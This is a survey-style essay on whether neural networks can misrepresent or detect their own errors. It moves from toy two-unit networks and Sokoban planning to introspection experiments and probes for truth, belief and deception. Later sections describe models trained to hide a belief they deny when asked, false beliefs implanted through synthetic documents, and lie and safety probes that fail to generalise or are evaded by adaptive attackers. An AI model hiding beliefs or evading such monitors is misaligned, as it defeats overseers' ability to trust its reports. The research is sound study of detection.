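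This will not help if two properties always occur together. In nearly all English sentences with a present-tense verb, the subject is plural exactly when the verb is. The state that Giulianelli and colleagues corrected might represent the number of the subject that the model has read, or the form of the verb that it expects. If it represents the subject, the state was wrong about a word in the sentence, and if it represents the verb, it was a bad prediction. Phrases like "a number of people are" separate the two to some extent, because the noun "number" is singular and the verb is plural. Harding accepts that where no such examples exist, it may be indeterminate which property the state represents.

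The same problem arises in the two-unit network. When we set u to 0 for a cow at night, both units are 0, as they are for a cow by day. A probe for "cow at night", which computes u minus v, now gives the wrong answer, so the edit fails the control condition. Also setting v to −1 would preserve this probe's reading and meet Harding's conditions, but no photograph gives v that value, so the network never enters this state on its own.

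Researchers therefore have to relax the control condition in practice, as Harding expects. The strength of the evidence for misrepresentation then depends on which other properties they checked and how much those changed.

### Whose standard defines an error

The test's largest assumption is in the word "improves". An output improves relative to a task, and Harding lets the researcher choose the task. Harding does this deliberately, to avoid the question of whether a language model's states mean anything independently of human interpretation. Yetman objects that the resulting claims are less general, because a claim that a state represents something for one task explains less about how the model will behave in others.

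Whether a language model's internal state counts as wrong can depend on the task we use to judge it. Suppose a quirky model reads "23 + 45 = 78" with Bob's name in the prompt and answers "True", and an edit to a late layer changes the answer to "False". The edit makes the model better at arithmetic but worse at the task its training rewarded. The original state therefore misrepresented the sum if we judge it by arithmetic, but was not wrong if we judge it by the training task.

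Ordinary language models raise the same difficulty, because the first stage of training rewards predicting the most likely next word, even when that word makes the sentence false. If a researcher edited an internal state so that the model made such a sentence true, the model's loss would increase, and by that measure the edit would have introduced an error instead of removing one. On Shea's theory, the model's training history would determine which task counts, but a model trained in several ways may have several tasks.

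*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) identifies a related choice between descriptions of a network. Suppose a simple algorithm matches a network on almost every input, and a more complicated one matches it on all of them. The exceptions are errors if the network is carrying out the simple algorithm, but not if it is carrying out the complicated one. So to say that a network misrepresents something, we may have to prefer the less accurate description.

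In the two-unit network, the simpler description is "horse" and the more accurate one is "horse or cow at night". One of two possible reasons the paper suggests for preferring the simpler one is that simple algorithms may better predict what a network will do with new inputs. This is a poor reason here, because "horse or cow at night" better predicts how the network will label a new cow at night.

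The other reason is that a larger system may treat some of the network's outputs as errors and correct them, so that the simple algorithm is an ideal the network moves towards. For the two-unit network, as with Buckner's theory, that system would have to include an engineer who knows which animals are in the photographs and retrains the network.

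## Studies of whether a network can detect its own errors

Harding's test for misrepresentation requires a researcher who knows the right answer and can write it into the network's state. Under Bickhard's criterion of system-detectable error, the network must be able to discover the mistake without that help. On Bickhard's account, a system does this by acting on an anticipated result and registering whether it occurs. A researcher can turn this account into four tests.

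| Test | What the network must do | How a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Before an action, one of its states indicates the internal result the action would have | Decode the result before the action happens |
| Choice | It chooses the action partly because of the anticipated result | Change the anticipation and see whether the action changes |
| Mismatch | One of its states depends on whether the actual result agrees with the anticipated one | Vary the anticipation and the result separately |
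| Consequence | That state changes later processing | Change or remove the state and see what happens later |

A network can easily seem to pass the mismatch test when it hasn't, because any network that receives the result of an action will have different states for different results, whether or not it predicted any of them.

### A lamp for the two-unit network

Suppose the two-unit network now watches live animals through a camera, in the same numbers as in the photographs, and can switch on a lamp. When the lamp is on, a new unit, w, is 1 if the animal looks like a horse and 0 if it looks like a cow. Before the lamp comes on, another unit, e, copies the value of u, and so indicates what w should be. The network switches on the lamp only if e is 1, perhaps because a farmer wants well-lit pictures of horses. A third new unit, m, is 1 if e was 1 and w is 0.

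| Animals | Number | u | Anticipated w (e) | Lamp | Actual w | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 50 | 1 | 1 | on | 1 | 0 |
| Cows by day | 40 | 0 | 0 | off | none | 0 |
| Cows at night | 10 | 1 | 1 | on | 0 | 1 |

The network passes the anticipation test because e gives the expected value of w, and the choice test because the lamp stays off if we set e to 0. The fact that m is 1 for cows at night isn't enough to show that it passes the mismatch test, because w alone separates the cows from the horses among the animals that the lamp lights up. But we could hold e at 0 for a cow at night and switch on the lamp by hand. Then w would still be 0, but m would change from 1 to 0 because e would match w.

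If m doesn't feed into the rest of the network, the network still labels the ten cows as horses, and only a researcher who reads m knows about the errors. If m instead resets u to 0 before the network gives its output, all 100 labels are right, and the network also passes the consequence test.

A broken bulb can still mislead the network, because w then stays at 0 for all 60 animals. The network withdraws 50 correct labels along with the ten wrong ones, and its score falls to 50.

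### Anticipating results with probabilities

Unit e is all or nothing, but most predictive networks assign probabilities. In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed describing a system's state entirely by such probabilities, in what they called a predictive state representation. A trial (they call it a "test") is a sequence of actions together with observations that might follow them. For a trial t and a history h of earlier actions and observations, p(t | h) is the probability that the observations in t would occur after h if the system took the actions in t. The state is a list of these probabilities for a few trials, chosen so that we can use the list to calculate the probability of any other trial.

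After each action a and observation o, the system updates the probability of every trial q in the list:

p(q | h, a, o) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h)

The trial aoq starts with a and o and continues with q. Suppose the network with the lamp can use only u. When u is 1, 50 of the 60 animals are horses, so the probability that the lamp will make w equal to 1 is 5/6. If w turns out to be 0, the probability that switching the lamp on again would make it 1 is 0 divided by 1/6, which is 0.

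This is close to what interactivism needs, because every number in the list concerns an input the system would receive after an action, rather than horses. It also suggests training a probe to decode the probability of each result of each available action, instead of "horse". A successful probe would still be evidence only of anticipation.

Probabilities also bring back a version of the disjunction problem. The surprise of a result is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the system gave it. If the system gives a horse-like reading a probability of 5/6, that reading has a surprise of 0.26 bits and a cow-like reading has 2.58 bits. The average over the 60 animals is 0.65 bits, which equals the uncertainty that u leaves about whether the animal is a horse, so no forecast based on u alone could do better. If e means "w will be 1", it is wrong about the ten cows, but if it means "w will be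 1 with a probability of 5/6", it is an accurate forecast and the ten cows don't count as errors.

The forecast for the next dark animal is a better clue to which interpretation is right than the corrected label, since even an accurate forecaster would change the label after receiving the cow-like reading. A system that had been certain of a horse should become less certain in its next forecast, while an accurate forecast needs no revision.

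### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. It learned from rewards, without being given a model of how moves change the board. Its internal state has a separate part for each square, and the network updates this state three times before each move.

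The researchers trained linear probes on the part of the network's state for a single square. One set predicted whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction, and another predicted whether the player would next step onto it and from where. Both sets did far better than probes that read the board directly. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the probes' predictions improved over the 15 extra updates, which suggests the network was still computing its plan.

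It is less clear whether this is anticipation in Bickhard's sense. The probes predict a mixture of what the player will do and what will happen to the boxes. A plan to push a box to the right isn't false if the player later takes another route. But the network receives the new board after each push, so it could compare the box's new position with the plan.

The evidence for choice is much stronger. Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in the first set and for a box in the second. The network normally chose the short route. They then added the probes' directions to the network's state to mark the short route as unused and point towards the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of the first set and pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of the second. Random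 directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. Edits to the first layer redirected the box in only 56.2% of the second set.

Bush and colleagues also watched the network form a route, apparently find it blocked, and replace it with a longer one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design does this. Its state consists of 96 grids of values laid out like the board, and 59 of them store routes. In one of these grids, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will move right. Clearing what these 59 grids had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Clearing 37 randomly chosen route grids still reduced it by 41.3%.

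The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a route meets an obstacle, the network puts negative values in the grid. The connections that extend routes then carry these values back along the route. This deletes its last few steps and lets another route develop.

So a conflict inside the network changes what it does next, much as the mismatch and consequence tests require. But the conflict is between the network's plan and its representation of the board, and it arises before the player has tried the route. Resolving it corrects the plan without checking whether the representation is right. If the network had misread a wall as floor, the plan would have agreed with that misreading, and only an attempted push could have revealed the mistake.

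Sokoban rarely provides that kind of surprise, because its rules are fixed and the whole board is visible. Bush and colleagues did test levels in which walls appeared and disappeared during play, and the network adapted its plans. But it could have done so by replanning from the new board, without detecting that the old plan had failed. A better experiment would compare two games that reach the same board, one in which the player pushes a box that, against the usual rules, doesn't move, and one in which the player waits. If the network detects failed pushes, its states should differ between the two games in a way that affects its next moves, and the difference should depend on the plan it had before the push.

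### Reward-prediction errors in a language model

Many learning programs choose actions by estimating how much reward each will eventually bring, and revise their estimates when the results differ. The size of the revision depends on the temporal difference error, or reward-prediction error:

δ = r + γ max Q(next) − Q(chosen)

Q(chosen) is the program's estimate of the total future reward from the action it took, and r is the immediate reward. Max Q(next) is its highest estimate for any action in the situation it has reached, and γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The error is positive if the outcome was better than estimated. Neuroscientists have linked similar signals to dopamine in several species.

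In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for this error inside Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. They described a simple game in the prompt. The model chose left or right, which led to one of two situations, and then chose left or right again to receive a reward. It played 100 separate runs of 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven rounds of each run, and often found the best strategy. A smaller version of the model did no better than chance.

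The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's states and compared the resulting features with the errors of a learning program fitted to the model's choices. The best match was a feature in block 34 of 80, with a correlation of 0.58. Turning this feature off made the model play worse and less like the learning program. When the researchers instead turned off the feature in that block least related to the error, the model's play did not become less like the program's. Forcing the best-matching feature to a negative value also weakened the later features that tracked expected rewards and errors.

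This comes closer to Bickhard's mechanism than the Sokoban studies do, because the result arrives after the action. The model has features that track expected reward, which is evidence of anticipation. The evidence that it uses them to choose moves is indirect, because the researchers edited the error feature rather than the features for expected reward. However, the learning program predicted the model's moves better than a version that used only immediate rewards.

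The evidence for mismatch depends on whether the feature follows the difference between expected and actual reward. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and Demircan and colleagues chose this feature because it matched the error best. A feature that followed the reward alone would also correlate with the error, because a large reward is usually larger than expected. Two details of the design help to address this concern. The first move of each round never earned a reward, so any error at that point had to come from the situation the model had reached. In some versions of the game, the rewards or the effects of the moves changed halfway through, and in the runs the researchers plotted, the feature jumped when the error did. The researchers could settle this by editing the model's expected reward, keeping the actual reward the same, and checking that the feature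 changed.

In two other tasks, the model chose no actions of its own. It predicted the moves of 50 learning programs crossing a five-by-five grid, and the researchers found features whose correlations with the programs' errors were at least 0.75. Turning off four of these features made the model's predictions worse. These errors are those of the programs being predicted, and a model can track another program's mistaken expectations without having any itself.

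The remaining task had no rewards. The model read a random walk through a network of words and predicted the next word. Turning off one error feature reduced its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The errors here are the model's own, but they concern the next word in a text rather than the result of an action.

### Words that a model did not choose

Each word a language model produces becomes part of its input for the next step. Producing a word is therefore an action whose result the model can detect, and a researcher can make the action fail by replacing the word.

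In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it, and asked whether the model had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident.

The model could have reached this answer by inferring from the sentence that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or by using the state it was in before the word appeared. Models can often do well the first way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own states by predicting labels that researchers had calculated from those states. Simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well as the models.

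To separate the two explanations, Lindsey changed the model's earlier state but not the text. Lindsey recorded the model's state when it was about to talk about bread, subtracted its average state for other words, and added the difference to the model's state while it read the sentence. The model then often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

Lindsey tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and also added a random word's direction to control for any effect of the edit itself. Adding the matching direction only after the word had appeared did not have the same effect, so the edit did not simply make the model more likely to say yes. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

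In terms of the four tests, the result ("bread") stays the same while the anticipation changes, and the model's verdict changes with the anticipation. The Sokoban and reward studies did not include this comparison. The model probably meets the choice test too, because its state before a word normally determines which word it writes.

But it is unclear what the edited state represents. The edit might make the model represent "bread" as the word it is about to say, or represent the sentence as being about bread, so that "bread" looks like a reasonable reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the edit had not overwritten the text. This does not show that the model's answer depended on an intention rather than on its understanding of the sentence, and Lindsey accepts that there are possibilities between the two. Lindsey also asked the model directly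 about the word, so it is unclear whether the mismatch would have any effect if nobody asked.

### Detecting a change or detecting an error

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its state and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and identified the concept on about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. On 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in general release claimed to detect one.

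Singh and colleagues argue that models might do this by detecting that something is unusual, without monitoring their own states as such. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so they repeated the experiment with open models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. In this condition, the model's states all arose from the text in the usual way. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often reported an injection in the new condition as well. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still failed to distinguish these trials from those with a real injection.

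This is a serious objection to calling the ability introspection, but it matters less for Bickhard's criterion. To detect that it has missed a fly, a frog need not represent its own brain states or know whether the fault lies in its eyes or its tongue. The interactivist objection is instead that the model has taken no action and anticipated no result, so the unusual state contradicts no expectation. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that reports an alteration whenever the overall size of a state passes a threshold. Such a rule could be very reliable without involving any anticipation.

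Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, give the best evidence so far of how a detected change affects what a model does next. They showed three open models ten labelled words and either added a concept's direction to the model's state at one word or made no change. The model had to give the affected word's label or answer "none". Guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time.

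| Model | Found the changed word (%) | Answered "none" when nothing had changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

Random directions of the same size produced accuracy below chance, so a simple threshold on size can't explain the results. The scores are inflated, though, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

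They then traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. Changing the outputs of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change, while changing those of one or two "router heads" in a later layer mainly affected which word it named. To separate these roles, they combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with a change at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with a change at another. The model named the router heads' word on about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on 3% to 5%. Restoring the gate heads to their values from an unchanged run suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the location of the change.

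Zou and colleagues describe a related result by Macar and colleagues, who found that features carrying evidence of an injection suppress later features that produce the default answer "no". Both cases meet the consequence test, because part of the network responds to an internal change and controls what follows. But neither case includes an action whose result the model anticipated.

The same method could help explain why models disown words. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads may compare the word that appeared with the word the model was about to write, but has not located them. If researchers found such heads, they could give them the values they had in a run in which the model chose the word itself. If the model then accepted "bread" without any edit to its earlier state, those heads would be good candidates for a mechanism that detects the mismatch.

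### An error detector outside the model

An error detector can be very accurate without the network taking part in the detection. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave the language model Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. They trained two probes on the model's internal state, one to predict the first digit of the model's answer and the other to predict the first digit of the correct answer. In the last layers, the better probes predicted each digit with more than 90% accuracy, even though the model got half of the sums wrong.

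Probes for the correct answer did badly at layer 5, even though other probes could already decode the two numbers there. This suggests that the later probes were not simply computing the sum from the two numbers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the later layers probably hold partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe refines and the model sometimes fails to use.

To detect errors, they flagged a sum when the two probes disagreed. They also trained single probes to predict directly whether the answer was right. Most of these detectors were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Without further training, the detectors were about 85% accurate on additions within longer word problems.

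Sun and colleagues use a program to subtract one answer from the other. Gemma's states may contain both answers, but their evidence does not show that the model detects the disagreement. Similarly, comparing u with v in the two-unit network reveals every error, although no part of the network makes the comparison.

They then used the detector to help the model correct itself. The detector flagged 200 of 685 steps in word problems, and 178 of these were wrong. For each flagged step, a program added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and asked the model to do the sum again. With the best wording, the model corrected 11.8% of the 178 errors and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

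The model, the probe and the program together could be described as a system that detects its own errors. They meet the consequence test, since the disagreement leads to another attempt. But the detector learned from the researchers' answer key, and nothing in the system anticipates the result of an action. The low rate of correction also shows that a signal that an answer is wrong helps the model little if it doesn't indicate how the answer is wrong.

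### Feedback while a network is running

In most cases, a network never detects the errors that shape it in training. A separate program calculates the loss and changes the weights. The network does not receive the loss as an input, and nobody calculates it after training ends. So the fact that a network learned from its errors doesn't show that it can detect them while running.

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts how animals and most AI systems learn. An animal continually acts and corrects its predictions at the same time. For example, its brain estimates which way its head is pointing, updates the estimate as the animal turns, and corrects it using feedback from the senses. Most AI systems instead learn from data that people have selected, and any learning through action comes later and is much shorter.

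Despite this contrast, a system trained passively may still be able to compare its predictions with what happens. A running language model has everything it needs to calculate how surprising each word is given its predictions. It gives each possible next word a probability, then receives the actual word as input, and its attention heads can draw on states from both moments. Text contains many stories and records in which somebody expects one thing and gets another, so training on text could reward a model for keeping track of such differences. The error features in Llama suggest that something like this happened.

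When a model writes text, the next word is normally its own output and so provides little feedback. Tools provide much more, but an agent that changes its code after a failed test may just have learned to respond to the words "test failed", without having predicted the result.

Programmers often write a test before the code it is meant to check, and run it once expecting it to fail. The error message is then the same as when finished code fails unexpectedly, so comparing the two cases could show whether a coding agent detects a mismatch with its expectation or only responds to the message. A researcher could use a probe to read the agent's expectation before each run, and look for a state that distinguishes the expected failure from the unexpected one. The researcher could then swap the expectations between the two cases without changing the message. If the agent then started to debug after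 the expected failure, or carried on as planned after the unexpected one, it would have met the mismatch and consequence tests with a result from outside the model. The researcher would still need to show that changing the expectation affects whether the agent runs the program in the first place.

Some networks also change their own weights while they run. Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, contains a memory that is trained to produce the right stored value for each new piece of input. The larger its error, the more its weights change. The network therefore has both a mismatch and a consequence of that mismatch built in, although the memory predicts a value to store rather than the result of an action.

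If the two-unit network worked this way and learned from its lamp, the weights leading to u would change each time a cow at night gave a cow-like reading. After enough of these changes, u might stop responding to cows at night. On Buckner's theory, the content of a state depends on how learning from prediction errors would change it. To find this out for a network with fixed weights, a researcher has to restart the training. If the network learned from its lamp, the researcher could leave it running and see which animals still activated u.

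## Probes used to detect truth, belief and deception

Developers of language models want to know whether a model believes what it says. On a common definition, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so detecting one requires evidence of what the model believes as well as what it says. Because a model that has lied may also lie when asked about its beliefs, researchers have tried to detect truth, belief and deception from its internal states.

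### Early truth probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell ran about 6,000 simple statements, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", through a language model. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from the model's states whether each statement was true. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they compared five layers and always tested the probe on a topic missing from its training data. The probes did well, which suggested that the model represented truth in general.

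People can label only statements whose truth they know, so labels are of limited help to anyone who hopes to learn something new from a model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. A probe gives these statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training reduces

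(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from giving both statements a probability of ½. That would give a loss of 0.25, whereas probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01.

Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time and the models' answers 67.2%. Burns and colleagues also began some prompts with a series of wrongly answered questions. This cut the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's states apparently still carried information that was missing from its answers.

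### Why the probes failed on negation

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods on a larger model and tested them on sentences containing "not". Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe correctly classified 81% to 83% of ordinary scientific statements, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones. Adding the ordinary scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to its training data raised its accuracy on negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

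The method without labels did no better. Its probes reached a very low loss but were between 50% and 57% accurate. In one layer, the probe gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. It had learned to detect the word "not", which keeps both terms of the loss low because exactly one statement in each pair contains that word. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting the average state for each kind of statement, but the correction failed here.

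*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation for the first failure. Truth affects a model's states along two directions, and along one of them the effect reverses in negated sentences. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe's score is then roughly

at + btn

where a and b measure how strongly the probe reads each direction. For ordinary statements the score is (a + b)t, so training on these alone gives the probe no reason to keep b small. For negated statements it is (a − b)t, and if b is larger than a, the probe reverses every verdict. A classifier that allows for this distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95%, according to a summary of *Truth is Universal*.

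Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection would remain even if every probe handled negation. Researchers have to train probes on uncontroversial statements, and for these, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online. Logical consistency cannot separate truth from these properties either, because the probability that a statement is both true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, is also 1.

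They compare the probe to a nephew whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. By reversing the uncle's predictions, the nephew can make excellent forecasts that depend entirely on what the uncle says. But the nephew's forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions.

### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein turn these objections into four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

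- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs fit together logically and survive rephrasing.
- Uniformity: one method of decoding works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state as a belief when it produces its output.

The accuracy standard resembles a principle that Donald Davidson applied to people. Someone interpreting an unknown language has to assume that its speakers are mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, because otherwise the interpreter could not match their words to anything. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, but this is much harder to test.

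To illustrate use, they imagine a model choosing whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If a researcher shifts the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become more likely to choose the newspaper. Most beliefs are harder to test because their effect depends on what the model is doing. True beliefs help both a model that informs people and one that deceives them, but lead the two to say different things.

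A belief must be able to be wrong, so the probe that best matches the true labels may not be the one that best detects a model's beliefs. Suppose a model is mistaken about 5 out of 100 statements. A perfect probe for its beliefs would match the true labels 95 times. A probe that matched all 100 would be detecting something other than what the model believes, but training on true labels would favour it. True labels favour v over u in the two-unit network for the same reason.

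The use standard would reject v. In a large model, where nobody knows in advance which states matter, a researcher also needs examples that the model gets wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein sensibly choose to start with true beliefs and leave systematically false ones for later, but false beliefs are where a truth probe and a belief probe should disagree.

### Giving a model a false belief

Researchers can create such cases by training a model to accept something false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with false claims, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they used a language model to write 40,000 documents that treated it as fact, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on those documents and an equal amount of ordinary web text.

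The researchers then tested whether the claim affected tasks that did not mention it. After this training, the model set the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Models usually kept their implanted claims when the researchers told them they had just learned something false, and when another model argued against the claims over several turns. When the researchers put a claim in the prompt instead, the model used it in similar tasks but often gave it up when challenged.

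The internal states showed the same difference. For most claims, training on documents produced states like those for true statements, while prompting did not. A truth probe that classifies the false cake claim as true may therefore be correctly detecting what the model believes. This is better evidence of belief than any score on true statements, because the probe's output follows what the model accepts rather than what is true.

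The results were different for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model that had learned the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it in physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text. The model's internal states for such claims also remained distinguishable from those for real knowledge. By the standard of coherence, there may be no single answer to what this model believes about gravity.

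After 40,000 documents, the cake claim is also common in text, which is one of the properties Levinstein and Herrmann warned a probe might detect. Comparing states also does not show that the model uses them. To test for use and error together, a researcher could shift the state for the cake claim towards false, leave other beliefs unchanged, and see whether the model goes back to writing 350°F in the oven code.

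### Transfer to new kinds of lie

A probe can separate lies from honest answers perfectly by detecting how the researcher worded the prompts. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, detected every lie about another, such as history. But all the requests for lies began by proposing a fiction game, and all the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference between the prompts.

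Tests across more varied settings give mixed results. The usual score is how often a detector ranks a lie above an honest answer, and guessing would score 0.5. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and probes for any of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake, did not work on these five. A probe for lies in settings where a false answer is expected scored about 0.28. Reversing its verdicts would raise the score to 0.72, so the probe is informative even though it usually ranks honest answers above lies.

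A probe trained on all the settings together did well on every one. The paper concludes that the model has general directions for truth, which would partly meet the uniformity standard. But a probe that computes a weighted sum can also succeed in every setting by combining several narrow signals, even if the model itself does not combine them.

A probe's training data also matters more than its name. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes that differ mainly in their training data, and notes that several "deception" probes learned to detect lies. But Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss this kind of deception.

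More flexible detectors also have trouble generalizing. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole language models to say whether they had lied. Scores rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Training on cases where a model denied being able to do something helped to detect deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Anthropic had earlier reported an average score of 0.82 on different data from simply asking models to classify their own statements.

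Hopkins and colleagues suspect that some of their labels are wrong. A model playing a company's spokesperson may accept the company's story about a product recall while in that role. If so, its false statement is not a lie, and a detector that learns to classify it as a lie is learning to recognise role-play. About a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this problem is general, and that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

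### Models that verifiably hide a belief

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to produce such examples at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and each acknowledges something in its reasoning that it denies in its answer. One model treats every user as a woman. It used feminine forms when asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

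Such a translation is evidence that the model uses its assumption about the user's gender, because the assumption shapes the answer even though the question never mentions gender. In one of the two base models, the gender assumption appeared in 78% of new cases on average. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to treat its user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. That model may have learned what to say about gender without forming a stable belief.

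Cooney and colleagues then compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
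| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, so it retained some signal, but its alarm threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. The second probe scored well (0.85) when a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, so its failure on the trained models probably came from the training, not the topic.

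A language model that read the reasoning as well as the answer scored 0.82. This score is inflated, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They acknowledge a circularity, since establishing what a model secretly believes is already a form of lie detection. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a language model judging from text was the best detector overall on an earlier benchmark, but could not detect lies that depended on what the model under test knew.

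### Probes in a deployed system

Google DeepMind uses probes for a different purpose in Gemini, its main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect users who want help with a cyberattack. The probes use internal states that Gemini already computes, so they need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation required for a second language model to check every request.

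Earlier designs often failed on long inputs. Suppose a probe scores every word and averages the scores. An attack contains 20 suspicious words that score 5 each, and the harmless words around them score −1 each. In a request of 40 words, the average is 2 and the probe flags the attack. In a document of 10,000 words, the average is about −0.99 and the probe misses it. One of the new designs uses the highest score instead, so adding harmless text doesn't lower the result.

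The researchers also combined the probe with a language model. They used the probe's result when its score was very low or very high, and sent the other requests to the language model. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty was large. The new designs did little against attackers who kept adjusting their requests until one got through.

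The developers can judge this system without knowing what Gemini believes, because the labels concern what the user asked for. They can measure missed attacks and false alarms on data unlike the training data. Those error rates don't depend on whether Gemini uses the states or whether the states can misrepresent a request.

### When a monitor needs evidence about content

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about belief, for example that there is at least a 95% chance a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They judge the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach.

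There are two reasons to want more than the weak hope. A single harmful act may be a mistake that the model is unlikely to repeat, but evidence that it also had a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again. A model could also have a harmful goal that it cannot report, which even a perfect lie detector would miss.

In the two-unit network, a monitor can catch all ten errors just by checking whether u and v differ, and no theory of content would improve it for these 100 photographs. But v succeeds because of its initial weights, so there is little reason to trust it on cows in snow.

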